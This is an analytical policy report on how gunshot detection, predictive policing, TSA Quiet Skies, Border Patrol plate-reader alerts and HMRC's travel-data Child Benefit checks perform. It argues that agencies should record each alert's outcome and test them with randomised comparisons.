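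Officers had also failed to record an arrival time for about 45% of the calls. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) similarly found that only 49.3% of 6.5 million calls from 2017 to 2021 had an arrival time. The dispatch times are complete, so the 22% figure for dispatch is more trustworthy than the 13% figure for arrival.

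By contrast, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, a study of Detroit, found no significant change in how long officers took to travel to calls, even though gunshot-related calls rose by 322%. It compares neighbourhoods that got sensors in March 2021 with others that got them in October 2022. Travel time excludes the wait for an officer to become free, which is where Chicago's clearest delay arose. Other top-priority calls in the covered neighbourhoods also fell by 10%, which would have freed some officers.

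Every dispatch to a gunshot alert in Chicago took up officers' time, whether or not anyone had fired a gun, so stricter review by the supplier would remove only the delay caused by wrong alerts. If 97% of the alerts were gunfire, as SoundThinking maintained, even perfect review would barely shorten the delay, and the city would have to hire more officers or give some real gunshots lower priority.

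### Faster arrival at shootings

Those delays have to be weighed against the time police gain from an alert when there has been a shooting. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports that ShotSpotter's alerts in Kansas City came 93 seconds before the first 911 call, a saving equal to nearly 12% of police travel time. In Chicago in 2024, officers took 11.9 minutes to respond to an alert and 14.3 minutes to respond to a 911 call alone.

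The total delay is larger than the total time saved. The covered districts handled roughly 870 of the most urgent calls a day, and a delay of nearly two minutes on each adds up to about 24 hours of extra waiting. Saving 93 seconds on each of 70 alerts comes to less than two hours. But a minute matters far more to someone with a bullet wound than to most callers, and when nobody dials 911, police would not respond at all without an alert.

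Wade, Nagy and colleagues (2024) reported in *Police have responded to gunfire 2.5 minutes faster when alerted by ShotSpotter* that about 75% of Chicago's alerts in early 2024 had no corresponding 911 call. As with the Washington and Oakland figures, some of those alerts were probably unreported gunfire and others not gunfire at all. CBS News found that, of the 143 victims whom officers helped after an alert that year, only seven had no 911 call. South Side Weekly obtained police figures for 2018 to 2024 showing that officers were far more likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest when a 911 call accompanied the alert.

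A 911 call can therefore confirm a gunshot alert, somewhat as the guard outside the shop confirms a burglar alarm. A city could send a car at once when a caller also reports gunfire, and put the other alerts behind urgent 911 calls. About three quarters of alerts would then wait longer, and so would about ten wounded people a year whom no one had called about. That is enough people that a council should decide whether to accept the delay, rather than a dispatcher with no free cars.

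Most studies of gunshot sensors find no reduction in crime, but their margins of error are wide enough to hide a worthwhile one, as VerBruggen noted in a 2025 review of the research. Piza, Mohler and Carter evaluated the sensors in Kansas City and Chicago for the US Justice Department's research institute, in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*. Police recovered more guns in covered areas and stopped closer to the reported gunfire, but Piza's summary lists no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or the share of gun crimes that police solved. Topper and Ferrazares found no clear change in gun arrests or victims either. The Detroit study found 6.5% less violent crime and 8.5% more non-violent crime, but both results were statistically weak.

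The most favourable evidence for gunshot sensors comes from a recent study by six researchers from the University of Chicago, Duke and Clemson, which covered more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) reports that victims in areas with sensors were less likely to die than victims in nearby areas without them, and that the difference could amount to 49 fewer deaths a year. At a contract price of $9 million, that would be under $200,000 per life saved, which is very cheap by public safety standards. The researchers cautioned that their findings are not conclusive.

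The figure of 49 is hard to reconcile with the seven victims in eight months who were found only because of the sensors. Even if all seven would otherwise have died, that is about ten lives a year. Most of the 49 would have to be people for whom somebody did call 911, but who survived because police arrived sooner. This is possible, since police can stop bleeding or drive a victim to hospital, but it would be remarkable if arriving two or three minutes sooner saved that many people.

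Type Investigations (2024), working with South Side Weekly, found that ShotSpotter's sensors also routinely missed gunfire inside their coverage area.

### Chicago without its sensors

Mayor Brandon Johnson let Chicago's ShotSpotter contract lapse, and the alerts stopped in September 2024. In May 2026, University of Chicago sociologist Rob Vargas and his Justice Project published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, which reports that police reached the most urgent calls not involving gunfire 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. The mayor said the data proved the city was "doing what works".

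The 4.2-minute improvement comes from comparing the six months before the shutdown, which include the summer, with the six months after it, which include the winter. Police are usually busier in summer. Response times also improved in areas that never had sensors, by about half as much. Vargas made a better comparison, using the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in former sensor areas and by 1.10 minutes in other areas, so at most 1.26 minutes could be due to the shutdown.

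That is close to the delay of nearly two minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived, which makes both results a little more believable. But much else changed in Chicago in those years, including how many calls had a recorded arrival time, so the match isn't proof. More than half of calls had no arrival time from 2017 to 2021, compared with 3 in 10 in 2026, according to the Investigative Project on Race and Equity's *Chicago’s 911 system is missing critical data on police response times*. If officers have started to log arrivals that they used to skip, the average could change even if actual response times did not.

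SoundThinking objected that the analysis had no peer review and a blank methodology file, and that its headline numbers could not be reproduced from its own data. The company also wanted Vargas to look at calls about gunshots instead of all emergencies. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reported that he called the critiques "not serious" and replied that the city had bought the system to reduce crime. Police data did not always separate ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls about gunfire, which made the company's preferred comparison impossible. That comparison would also have left out people calling about other emergencies, who are the ones who might be waiting longer.

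The objection that the study does not show causation is stronger, and Vargas accepts it. "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," he told the city council, according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) criticised the mayor for relying on the analysis. VerBruggen, who supports the technology where police can make good use of it, told The College Fix that the study was not causal but that lost police time was "a fair issue to raise".

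Homicides in the former sensor areas fell by 32% between the same two periods, and violent crime fell by 11%. Supporters of the sensors had predicted increases. The shutdown probably didn't cause the fall, since violence was also dropping in places where the city had expanded other prevention programmes. But if losing the sensors led to more killings, the increase was too small to show up against that trend.

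### Contracts and votes

Chicago was paying about $9 million a year for gunshot detection. Detroit had spent $7 million since 2021, and *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (Michigan Advance, 2026) described the city's response-time data as mixed. The city council still voted 5 to 4 in June 2026 to renew the contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December, even though there is little data to show that the technology works (Buchanan, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026).

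These prices don't include the police time that a council also commits when it approves a contract for sensors. Chicago's 75 hours a day add up to about 27,000 a year, and the number of alerts had grown from around 70 a day to 122 by 2024.

Chicago may soon pay for both again. The council ordered the city to look for a replacement, and the mayor's 2026 budget has $5 million for software that could go towards one, down from $9 million in 2025. Voters overwhelmingly backed gunshot detection in a November referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later the council gave the city's purchasing chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city wants a system that covers all of Chicago and reports gunfire within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. The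 requirements that WTTW News described don't include evidence that the police could answer the alerts without keeping callers waiting.

### A study that could settle it

The 93 seconds in Kansas City, and possibly lives saved in Chicago, support having police act on alerts at once, but supporters of this approach don't yet have a good answer to the slower response to everyone else. Checking alerts first removed nine trips in ten in Salt Lake City, an impressive result, but this approach suits events that can wait for a guard. The evidence best fits the third position, because fines, staffing levels and dispatch priorities explain much of the difference between success and failure. This doesn't mean cities should give up the sensors, since a force with officers to spare might get the benefit with little effect on other police work.

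VerBruggen's suggestion of a randomised experiment is a good one, and Chicago is well placed to run it. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is already revising its plan for a pilot. Chicago could draw lots each week to decide which districts send a car immediately to every alert and which send one only when someone has also called 911. Researchers would then compare dispatch times for other emergencies, victims found, evidence recovered and people stopped. Testing whether the sensors are worth having at all would require some districts to go without them.

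The city would need to own the data. Under the old contract, SoundThinking owned what its sensors recorded, and Vargas told the council that this prevented outsiders from checking the company's claims.

Researchers could use such an experiment to measure delays to other calls within months, because there are hundreds of calls a day, but measuring an effect on deaths would take much longer. Chicago had about 2,800 shooting victims a year in the period the November study covered, and 49 lives is less than 2% of that number. If one victim in six dies, researchers would need around 15,000 victims, or more than five years of shootings across the whole city, to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

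## Whether an agency can learn that its alerts are wrong: crime predictions and traveller screening

Researchers could measure the delay that gunshot alerts caused in Chicago because dispatchers log every emergency call, including the many unrelated to gunfire. An agency that keeps records only on the people and places its software picks out has nothing to compare them with. Many police forces had this problem in the 2010s, when they bought software that forecast crime from past crime records. Officers patrolled where the software sent them and recorded the crimes they saw there, and those records went into the next forecast.

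### A city with two districts

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Their city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer comes across a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

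Suppose the districts are equally dangerous, and a day's patrol in either one finds a crime one time in ten. By chance, A starts with two recorded crimes and B with one, so the officer has a 2/3 chance of going to A. If the next recorded crime is in A, that chance rises to 3/4. If it is in B, the chance falls to 1/2. The first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so on average the chance stays at 2/3 instead of moving towards the correct share of 1/2. Over many years, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(2, 1) distribution. A has a 75% chance of ending up with most of the patrols and a 19% chance of getting more than nine tenths.

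Luck matters less when the records go back further. If A began with 609 recorded crimes and B with 379, A would get about 62% of the patrols almost permanently, because each new crime would barely change the ratio.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn holds n(A) and n(B) balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

11·n(B) / (10·n(A) + 11·n(B))

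With 50 balls each, the formula gives 52.4%, which is also B's true share of the crime. Once B holds 52.4% of the balls, the formula gives 54.8%, and at 90% it gives 90.8%. The result is always a little higher than the share B already has, so B's share stops rising only at 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although it has only slightly more crime.

The proof is about the very long run. By the same equations, with a gap this small, a city that started with 50 records in each district would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes before B got 90% of the patrols. However, real forecasting software discards old records, which makes the shift much faster. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day and used estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts, the simulated patrols moved towards a single district within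 1,000 days, although that district's correct share was 56.7%.

### Calls from residents, and a way to correct the records

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. The table shows where the patrols end up if these reports get half the weight in the forecast:

| Crime rate in A and B | Correct share of patrols for B | Share using only officers' records | Share with half the weight on residents' reports |
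|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | Random, depending on early records | 50% |
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

Reports weaken the loop without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but the errors in the last column are small enough for a police chief to accept. The loop is therefore a much bigger problem for drug offences, which officers mostly discover themselves, than for burglaries, which victims report.

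The last column also assumes that people in both districts report crime at the same rate, which may be wrong. Only 41% of American victims of violent crime told the police about it, according to government figures from 2019.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is simple. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. Take 1,000 patrols and crime rates of 10% and 11%. The 900 patrols in A find 90 crimes, of which the police keep 9. The 100 patrols in B find 11 crimes, of which they keep 9.9 on average. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 is the true ratio of 10 to 11, even though A got nine times as many patrols. (A force that dislikes throwing records away can instead give each one a weight that shrinks as patrols increase, as survey statisticians do.)

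The correction worked in simulations of PredPol, the software that Santa Cruz later banned. It kept the forecasts for Oakland around the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise, whereas uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly from one run to the next.

A police force can apply the correction only if it records where its officers went and whether an officer or a resident reported each crime. It must also keep sending some patrols to every district, because weighting cannot recover information from a place that nobody visits.

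### Simulated patrols in Oakland and real ones in Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from an earlier paper, *To predict and serve?*, in which Lum and Isaac (2016) fed the city's 2010 drug crime records into PredPol's published algorithm. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, but according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed in a second simulation that the extra officers would find extra crime, the forecasts became even more concentrated.

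In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce those laws selectively. This is a good reply to the Oakland maps, and it fits the urn model, in which the choice of crimes matters a great deal. Critics also doubted that people use drugs where they live. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that most of the incidents involved possession, and that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

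PredPol's founders had evidence from real patrols, which the simulations lacked. In Los Angeles, they chose at random each day whether officers got a map from the software or from a police analyst. In 2015 they reported that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, while those using the analysts' maps had no clear effect. According to The Markup (2021), a later study by the founders found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests under both kinds of map.

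The random assignment makes this much better evidence than a simulation, although the people who ran the trial had a product to sell. Analysts also work from past crime records, so both maps could send too many officers to the same neighbourhoods, and the arrest comparison would not reveal it.

In another study, one of the founders and his colleagues found that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much police patrolling as white residents. An article in the AI Incident Database says they also found a way to reduce the gap, but that it made the forecasts less accurate.

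### Plainfield, where officers ignored the forecasts

A crime forecast is harder to check against what happened than a weather forecast. If officers patrol the predicted location and no burglary occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred a burglar.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined one city where police visits to the predicted spots could have had little effect on the results. Reporters had obtained forecasts made by PredPol (by then renamed Geolitica) for 38 places, but only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied a usable record of when officers visited the predicted spots. Its police had paid for the software but, officials said, rarely if ever used it. Of 23,760 predictions between February and December 2018, officers visited only 129 in time, apparently by coincidence. The Markup excluded those and compared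 the remaining 23,631 with crime reports.

Each prediction specified a type of crime, a shift of nearly 12 hours, and a box about 500 feet on each side. Fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The predictions matched 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the software was meant to predict.

The software's robbery and assault predictions matched a crime about once in 180. Random boxes would have matched roughly once in 2,000, because Plainfield covers about six square miles and any particular robbery is very unlikely to fall in a particular box during a particular shift. The software therefore did about eleven times as well as chance for robbery and assault, but only about twice as well for burglary. The Markup judged the predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is too harsh for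 robbery and assault.

Doing eleven times better than chance is still not impressive for software that costs money. The Markup cites a Seattle study that found half of all reported crime on 4.5% of the city's blocks. An officer who knew those blocks would also do eleven times better than chance. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using the software, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

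The crime reports didn't record whether a resident or an officer had reported each incident, so even Plainfield could not have applied the correction for feedback.

#### What police use now

PredPol no longer exists. Its maker, Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar SoundThinking product. American police forces could therefore still buy crime forecasts in 2025 and 2026, but no public register shows how many do. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that more than 30 British police forces had used software to forecast where crime would happen. That August, the British government announced a competition to build a national crime-prediction map by 2030.

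The newer American controversies mostly concern alerts about something a sensor has detected, such as a face, a number plate or a loud bang. An officer can at least check these on the spot, but has nothing as definite to look for when the alert is a forecast that a traveller might be dangerous.

### Quiet Skies: from a travel rule to an air marshal

From 2012 to 2025, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a programme of this sort, called Quiet Skies, to find dangerous passengers who were not yet on the government's terrorist watchlist.

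TSA analysts used intelligence to write rules for flagging travellers. A traveller could match a rule by following a route that intelligence linked to terrorists, or by giving an airline the same contact details as a suspect. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* explains that one set of rules, Silent Partner, applied to flights into the United States, and that Quiet Skies used some of those rules to keep flagging people on domestic flights after they arrived. Software applied the rules to airline bookings. A match put a code on the person's boarding pass, and screeners then searched the passenger and the luggage more thoroughly. After a set period, the software took the person off the list.

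For the first six years, nothing more happened to the flagged passengers. In March 2018 the TSA began sending air marshals, the armed officers who guard flights, to follow them through airports and on to planes. The marshals noted behaviour such as sweating, fidgeting and staring. In a blog post that year, the TSA compared the practice to putting more police in a neighbourhood under threat and said the rules took no account of race or religion.

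Lawyers and privacy officials reviewed the rules every quarter, but nobody reviewed each match. The case of Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress who is now director of national intelligence, shows how little anyone had to know about a passenger before a rule flagged them. According to HSGAC Minority (2025), a paper by the Senate committee's Democratic staff, TSA officials told Senate staff that a person on the terrorist watchlist had booked a flight for her, and that this person's contact details in her reservation triggered a rule. The TSA said no official had influenced the match. Under that rule, the software cleared a passenger after three encounters or 20 days, whichever came first.

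A TSA official who looked into Gabbard's case before sending marshals would have found much of the explanation in her public record. A check would also have helped in two cases that Senator Paul's office described, in which marshals had to watch a pilot who was flying the plane and a government officer who was deporting someone. The marshal watching the pilot reportedly raised concerns and was told to carry on. A marshal in that position has found a false positive, and the agency could have used the report to fix the rule.

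The TSA also changed its privacy rules to match what air marshals were already doing. The rules had prohibited using the list for anything beyond extra checks at the checkpoint. Marshals used it anyway for more than a year before the TSA updated the rules in April 2019, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. In October 2018, Congress had told the agency to build Quiet Skies into its scheduling of air marshals, although nobody had yet shown that following these passengers achieved anything.

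### 58 names on a watchlist

In 2018 TSA officials told members of Congress that marshals had closely monitored about 5,000 US citizens since March and found none of them suspicious. Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* (2020) quotes this account, which came from people with knowledge of the meeting.

A November 2020 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that the TSA had set no goals for results and had no measures to show whether the programme worked. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 had kept some people on the list after they should have come off it, and some flagged passengers never got the extra search because of errors with their boarding passes. The TSA agreed to create an oversight council and performance measures but rejected the finding that it had planned the programme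 badly.

The agency's head, David Pekoske, responded that 58 of the travellers Quiet Skies had flagged between 2014 and 2019 were by then on the watchlist as known or suspected terrorists. He said this made flagged travellers about 30 times more likely to be a high risk than a random passenger, according to the Los Angeles Times article *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020).

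Even if that is right, perhaps three of the 5,000 people whom marshals followed in 2018 would belong on the watchlist. Fewer than 7,000 watchlist records in November 2022 concerned US citizens or permanent residents, which is about 1 American in 50,000. Thirty times that rate is about 1 in 1,600.

The figure of 30 may also overstate how often the flags were correct, because the rules and the watchlist draw on some of the same intelligence. If a suspect books somebody's flight, the booking can trigger a Quiet Skies rule and later help put the passenger on the watchlist. The TSA says that matching a rule was not enough to nominate someone for the watchlist, but that an incident at the airport could be. In that case, the extra attention would have helped create the evidence that the flag was correct, much as patrols create crime records.

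Being on the terrorism watchlist doesn't prove that someone is dangerous, either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 289 complaints from Americans about watchlist problems between late 2021 and September 2023. In 88 of them (30%), the government removed the person from the list, according to HSToday's *GAO: 7 Ways to Check Your Status on the Terrorism Watchlist*. People who complain are probably more likely than others to be listed by mistake, so the error rate for the whole list may well be lower.

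Most of the period Pekoske chose came before marshals joined the programme, so the 58 names are very weak evidence of whether following people on planes was useful. Following them was the expensive part, whereas the intelligence work behind Quiet Skies cost about $1.2 million over its first six years.

### How the programme ended

On 5 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, announced she was closing Quiet Skies. Her department said the programme cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. Senator Joni Ernst later said it had covered 180,000 flights since 2018. If both figures are right, the programme cost nearly $8,000 per flight.

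The government may not have saved that money. Tristan Leavitt, a lawyer for several air marshals, told a Senate hearing that he had no reason to think anyone had lost a job, because the marshals had moved to other missions (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program*, 2026). The more important loss was probably the other work the marshals could have done in those seven years.

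Quiet Skies never stopped an attack, but that is limited evidence against it, because attacks on planes are so rare that a good programme could easily go 13 years without having one to stop. It may also have deterred someone, though probably not before July 2018, when news reports first made it public.

Noem also called Quiet Skies a "political rolodex of the Biden Administration", used against its opponents and to benefit its friends. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reported that she published no evidence from her department's internal investigation. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, said that Noem was lying and that Gabbard's selection had been automatic.

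The TSA under President Trump told the Senate committee that Gabbard had first matched a rule on 20 July 2024, two days before she criticised Kamala Harris on television. Republicans pointed out that marshals began to follow her shortly after that criticism, but the present evidence favours an automated match over a political motive. There is slightly more evidence for the suspicion of favouritism. A department official told CBS News that the TSA had taken Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband off the list after she spoke to the agency's head, though her spokesperson said that Shaheen had not known about the monitoring.

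The programme continued for nearly five years after an audit found no measure of its results, and it ended amid a dispute about politics. With better records, the programme might have ended sooner, or the TSA might have had a reason to keep some of its rules.

Passengers could rarely report mistakes, because they usually didn't know that anyone was following them. Christine Crowder, who was on a different list, found out in 2021 only because her husband Mark was an air marshal and saw her name in the system. The system wrongly listed her as having entered the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January. He told his managers at once, but marshals still followed her on about 13 flights, until April 2023.

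### Traffic stops with a hidden reason

Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol's software have the same difficulty. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes how the software, which looks for smugglers, can flag a car for a travel pattern such as a quick trip to the border region and back. Some of the cameras that read the number plates are hidden in traffic barrels. Agents can look at the pattern and pass a tip to the local police. An officer then follows the car, waits for a traffic offence, stops the driver and questions them. Police call this a "whisper" or "wall" stop because it hides the real reason for the stop.

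A person is involved at each of the last few steps, but the agent who checks the alert has little to check it against besides the travel data that produced it, and the officer on the road has only what the agent reports.

In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had spent a night near the border and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him at the roadside for more than an hour and searched his car. They found nothing, and one deputy said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

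In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Officers found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, and they arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said customers had paid in cash, as they often do in the communities the company serves. Prosecutors brought no charges and dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. Clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost the employer about $20,000.

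Here the financial suspicion came from what officers found in the truck. Financial alerts can also come from banks, which in the United States must report suspicious-looking transactions to the Treasury and are not allowed to tell the customer. If police question someone because of such a report, that person may never learn about it and so can't explain the payment to the bank that filed it.

#### Why the mistakes don't reach a judge

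American courts usually examine a stop when prosecutors want to use what the police found. If the police find nothing, there is normally no prosecution and no hearing. If the deputy was right that nine stops in ten turn up nothing, judges could hear about at most 100 of every 1,000 stops. All of those would be successful, so the judges would see no sign that the alerts were often wrong.

Judges may not hear about the alerts in those 100 cases either. The police report gives speeding or a faulty indicator as the reason for the stop. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras.

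The traffic offence also makes the stop hard to challenge. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car, whatever the officer's real motive. The police need further grounds for suspicion if they hold the driver for longer than it takes to deal with the offence. A court would then want to know how reliable the alert was, but a defence lawyer won't raise the question without knowing that there was an alert.

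Schott learned about the alert about him because he sued. His lawyers recovered group chat messages between deputies and federal agents that the deputy had deleted from his phone. Few people will sue over an hour-long roadside stop.

The agency may know little more than the courts. A former agent in California said the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another region knew of no successful search based only on plate patterns. Both accounts could be true, since the agent may have counted only the cars he chose himself. If the agency properly recorded each alert and its outcome, someone could quickly check how often the alerts led to contraband.

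Funding has grown without that record. The agency in charge of the Border Patrol is due to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance, including licence plate readers. A federal grant programme that pays for plate readers and overtime for local police has $450 million for the next four years, up from $342 million for the previous four. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency in November 2025 asking for details of the plate readers, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

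### What the agencies would have to write down

For every alert, an agency needs to record the time, the rule that produced it, what officers did and what they found, including when they found nothing. It should record the time and the rule before anyone acts, so that nobody can leave out the failures later. When an alert leads officers to stop someone for a traffic offence, the police report should mention both the alert and the offence. The agency can use these records to calculate each rule's precision and drop the bad rules.

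An agency also needs a comparison group, since a rule that finds contraband in 10% of the cars it flags is useless if 10% of all cars on that road carry some. Police can't legally stop random drivers to look for drugs, but customs officers at border crossings already inspect some vehicles at random. If they searched 1,000 flagged vehicles and 1,000 random ones, and found contraband in 100 of the flagged vehicles and 10 of the random ones, the alerts would clearly have some value. The result would apply to traffic at the border and might be different on a highway in Houston.

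The TSA had an even better comparison available. Most passengers with the special code on their boarding passes had been selected at random, and screeners generally didn't know why any passenger had the code and gave them all the same search. The agency could have compared how often screeners found weapons, false documents and other items on the randomly selected passengers and on the others, with no risk that screeners would look harder at the people they suspected. It could not have measured terrorism this way, because at a rate of 1 in 50,000, even 100,000 random passengers would include only about two people from the watchlist.

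A police force can test its crime forecasts by hiding a random selection of them from its officers and checking how often crimes happen in the predicted places, as Plainfield did by accident.

Border officials say that releasing details would help criminals avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep camera locations secret, but not to withhold totals. Germany publishes how many air passengers its software flags and how many arrests follow, without revealing the travel patterns the software looks for. An inspector general or a judge could also see the full records in private. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's homeland security committee, has proposed a law requiring data on extra screening of travellers, including whether it works. The committee approved an earlier version, and Peters said in September 2025 that he was updating the bill.

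## Whether expected savings weaken the checks: benefit and tax agencies

Benefit offices usually find out when an alert was wrong because families who lose their money complain, whereas border agents who flag the wrong car seldom hear about it. But finance ministries tend to count the savings from benefit alerts in advance, and managers might drop a check to avoid falling short. Evidence on whether this happens comes from cases in four countries, and it is much stronger in Australia than in Britain.

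### HMRC's pilot, and the budget that relied on it

HMRC's search for parents who kept claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad is the best-documented recent case because of the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that these records could not prove where anyone lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a family that cancels a holiday at the last minute still appears to have left. The pilot also used no ferry or train records, so it missed some journeys home.

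Experienced compliance staff therefore first looked each claimant up in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE). If the person had kept earning wages in Britain, HMRC dropped the case without telling the family. This removed 12% of the matches. The check takes some judgement, because a pension or a foreign employer can look like a British job. It also doesn't cover the self-employed.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and suspended their payments immediately. It concluded that 61% of them were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. Some of the 61% may have been entitled to the money, because HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply.

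In the Autumn Budget of October 2024, two months before the pilot ended, the Treasury gave HMRC money for extra staff based on interim figures. The budget documents included an estimate of £355 million in net savings. HMRC expected the travel data to save £366 million over five years, before costs. Some smaller projects brought the total to £389 million for an outlay of £28 million, which is the source of the 14:1 return. British departments usually have to show a return of only 3:1.

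These savings are partly a guess about how long the ineligible claims would have continued. HMRC's forecast for the first year was £128 million from 20,475 claims, or about £6,250 each. A family with two children gets roughly £2,340 a year, so saving £6,250 on a claim of that size means it would otherwise have run for more than two and a half years.

### The check moves to the end

HMRC had planned to staff the full rollout with people from its tax credits work, who had experience of compliance cases. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and judged the PAYE check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials decided to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

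No senior official was responsible for the project as a whole, and nobody formally assessed what the change would do to claimants. A cross-government board approved the wider use of the data in July without hearing about the change, because HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter.

The same workshop agreed on a longer form for people who had travelled to most of Europe. It had 73 questions, compared with 14 on the pilot's form, and HMRC didn't test it. In another change, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of flights instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents had to explain absences from before their child was born.

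About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland. People there can fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so no airline records their return to the UK.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since a member of staff made each decision to suspend a payment. The distinction matters legally because data protection law restricts decisions made solely by software. But staff no longer had the payroll record, which was the quickest way to spot a mistake.

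The National Audit Office compared the outcomes. It excluded from its percentages the cases that other early checks had removed, so the PAYE check's share of the pilot is 13% in this comparison instead of 12%.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 13% (before suspension) | 22% (after suspension) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 34% | 37% |
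| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

The late check explains only part of the harm. Checking first would have spared 5,327 families a suspension. Another 8,829 families showed in some other way that they were eligible. Most of them would probably have lost their payments even with the check in place, because HMRC had also suspended first and asked afterwards in the pilot. There, 39% of the families whose payments it stopped turned out to be eligible, and HMRC took the result as support for suspending at once.

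The fall from 54% to 38% is harder to interpret. HMRC attributes it to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The longer search period may also have contributed, since somebody who was abroad four years ago has had time to return.

### What the savings figure leaves out

HMRC calculates that the first rollout still saved £60 million. In essence, an estimate of this kind is

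savings = N · p · v

where N is the number of matches investigated, p is the share that turn out to be ineligible, and v is the average sum that HMRC avoids paying on each ineligible claim. For the first rollout, N · p was about 9,500 claims and v was about £6,300.

Moving the payroll check hardly affects any of these quantities, because the check mostly clears people who are entitled to the money. The move does affect how many entitled families go without the money for weeks, which the formula leaves out. HMRC could have wrongly suspended another 10,000 families and reported the same £60 million. Calls, staff time and damage to public trust would all have grown, but HMRC had no targets for claimants' experience that would have shown this.

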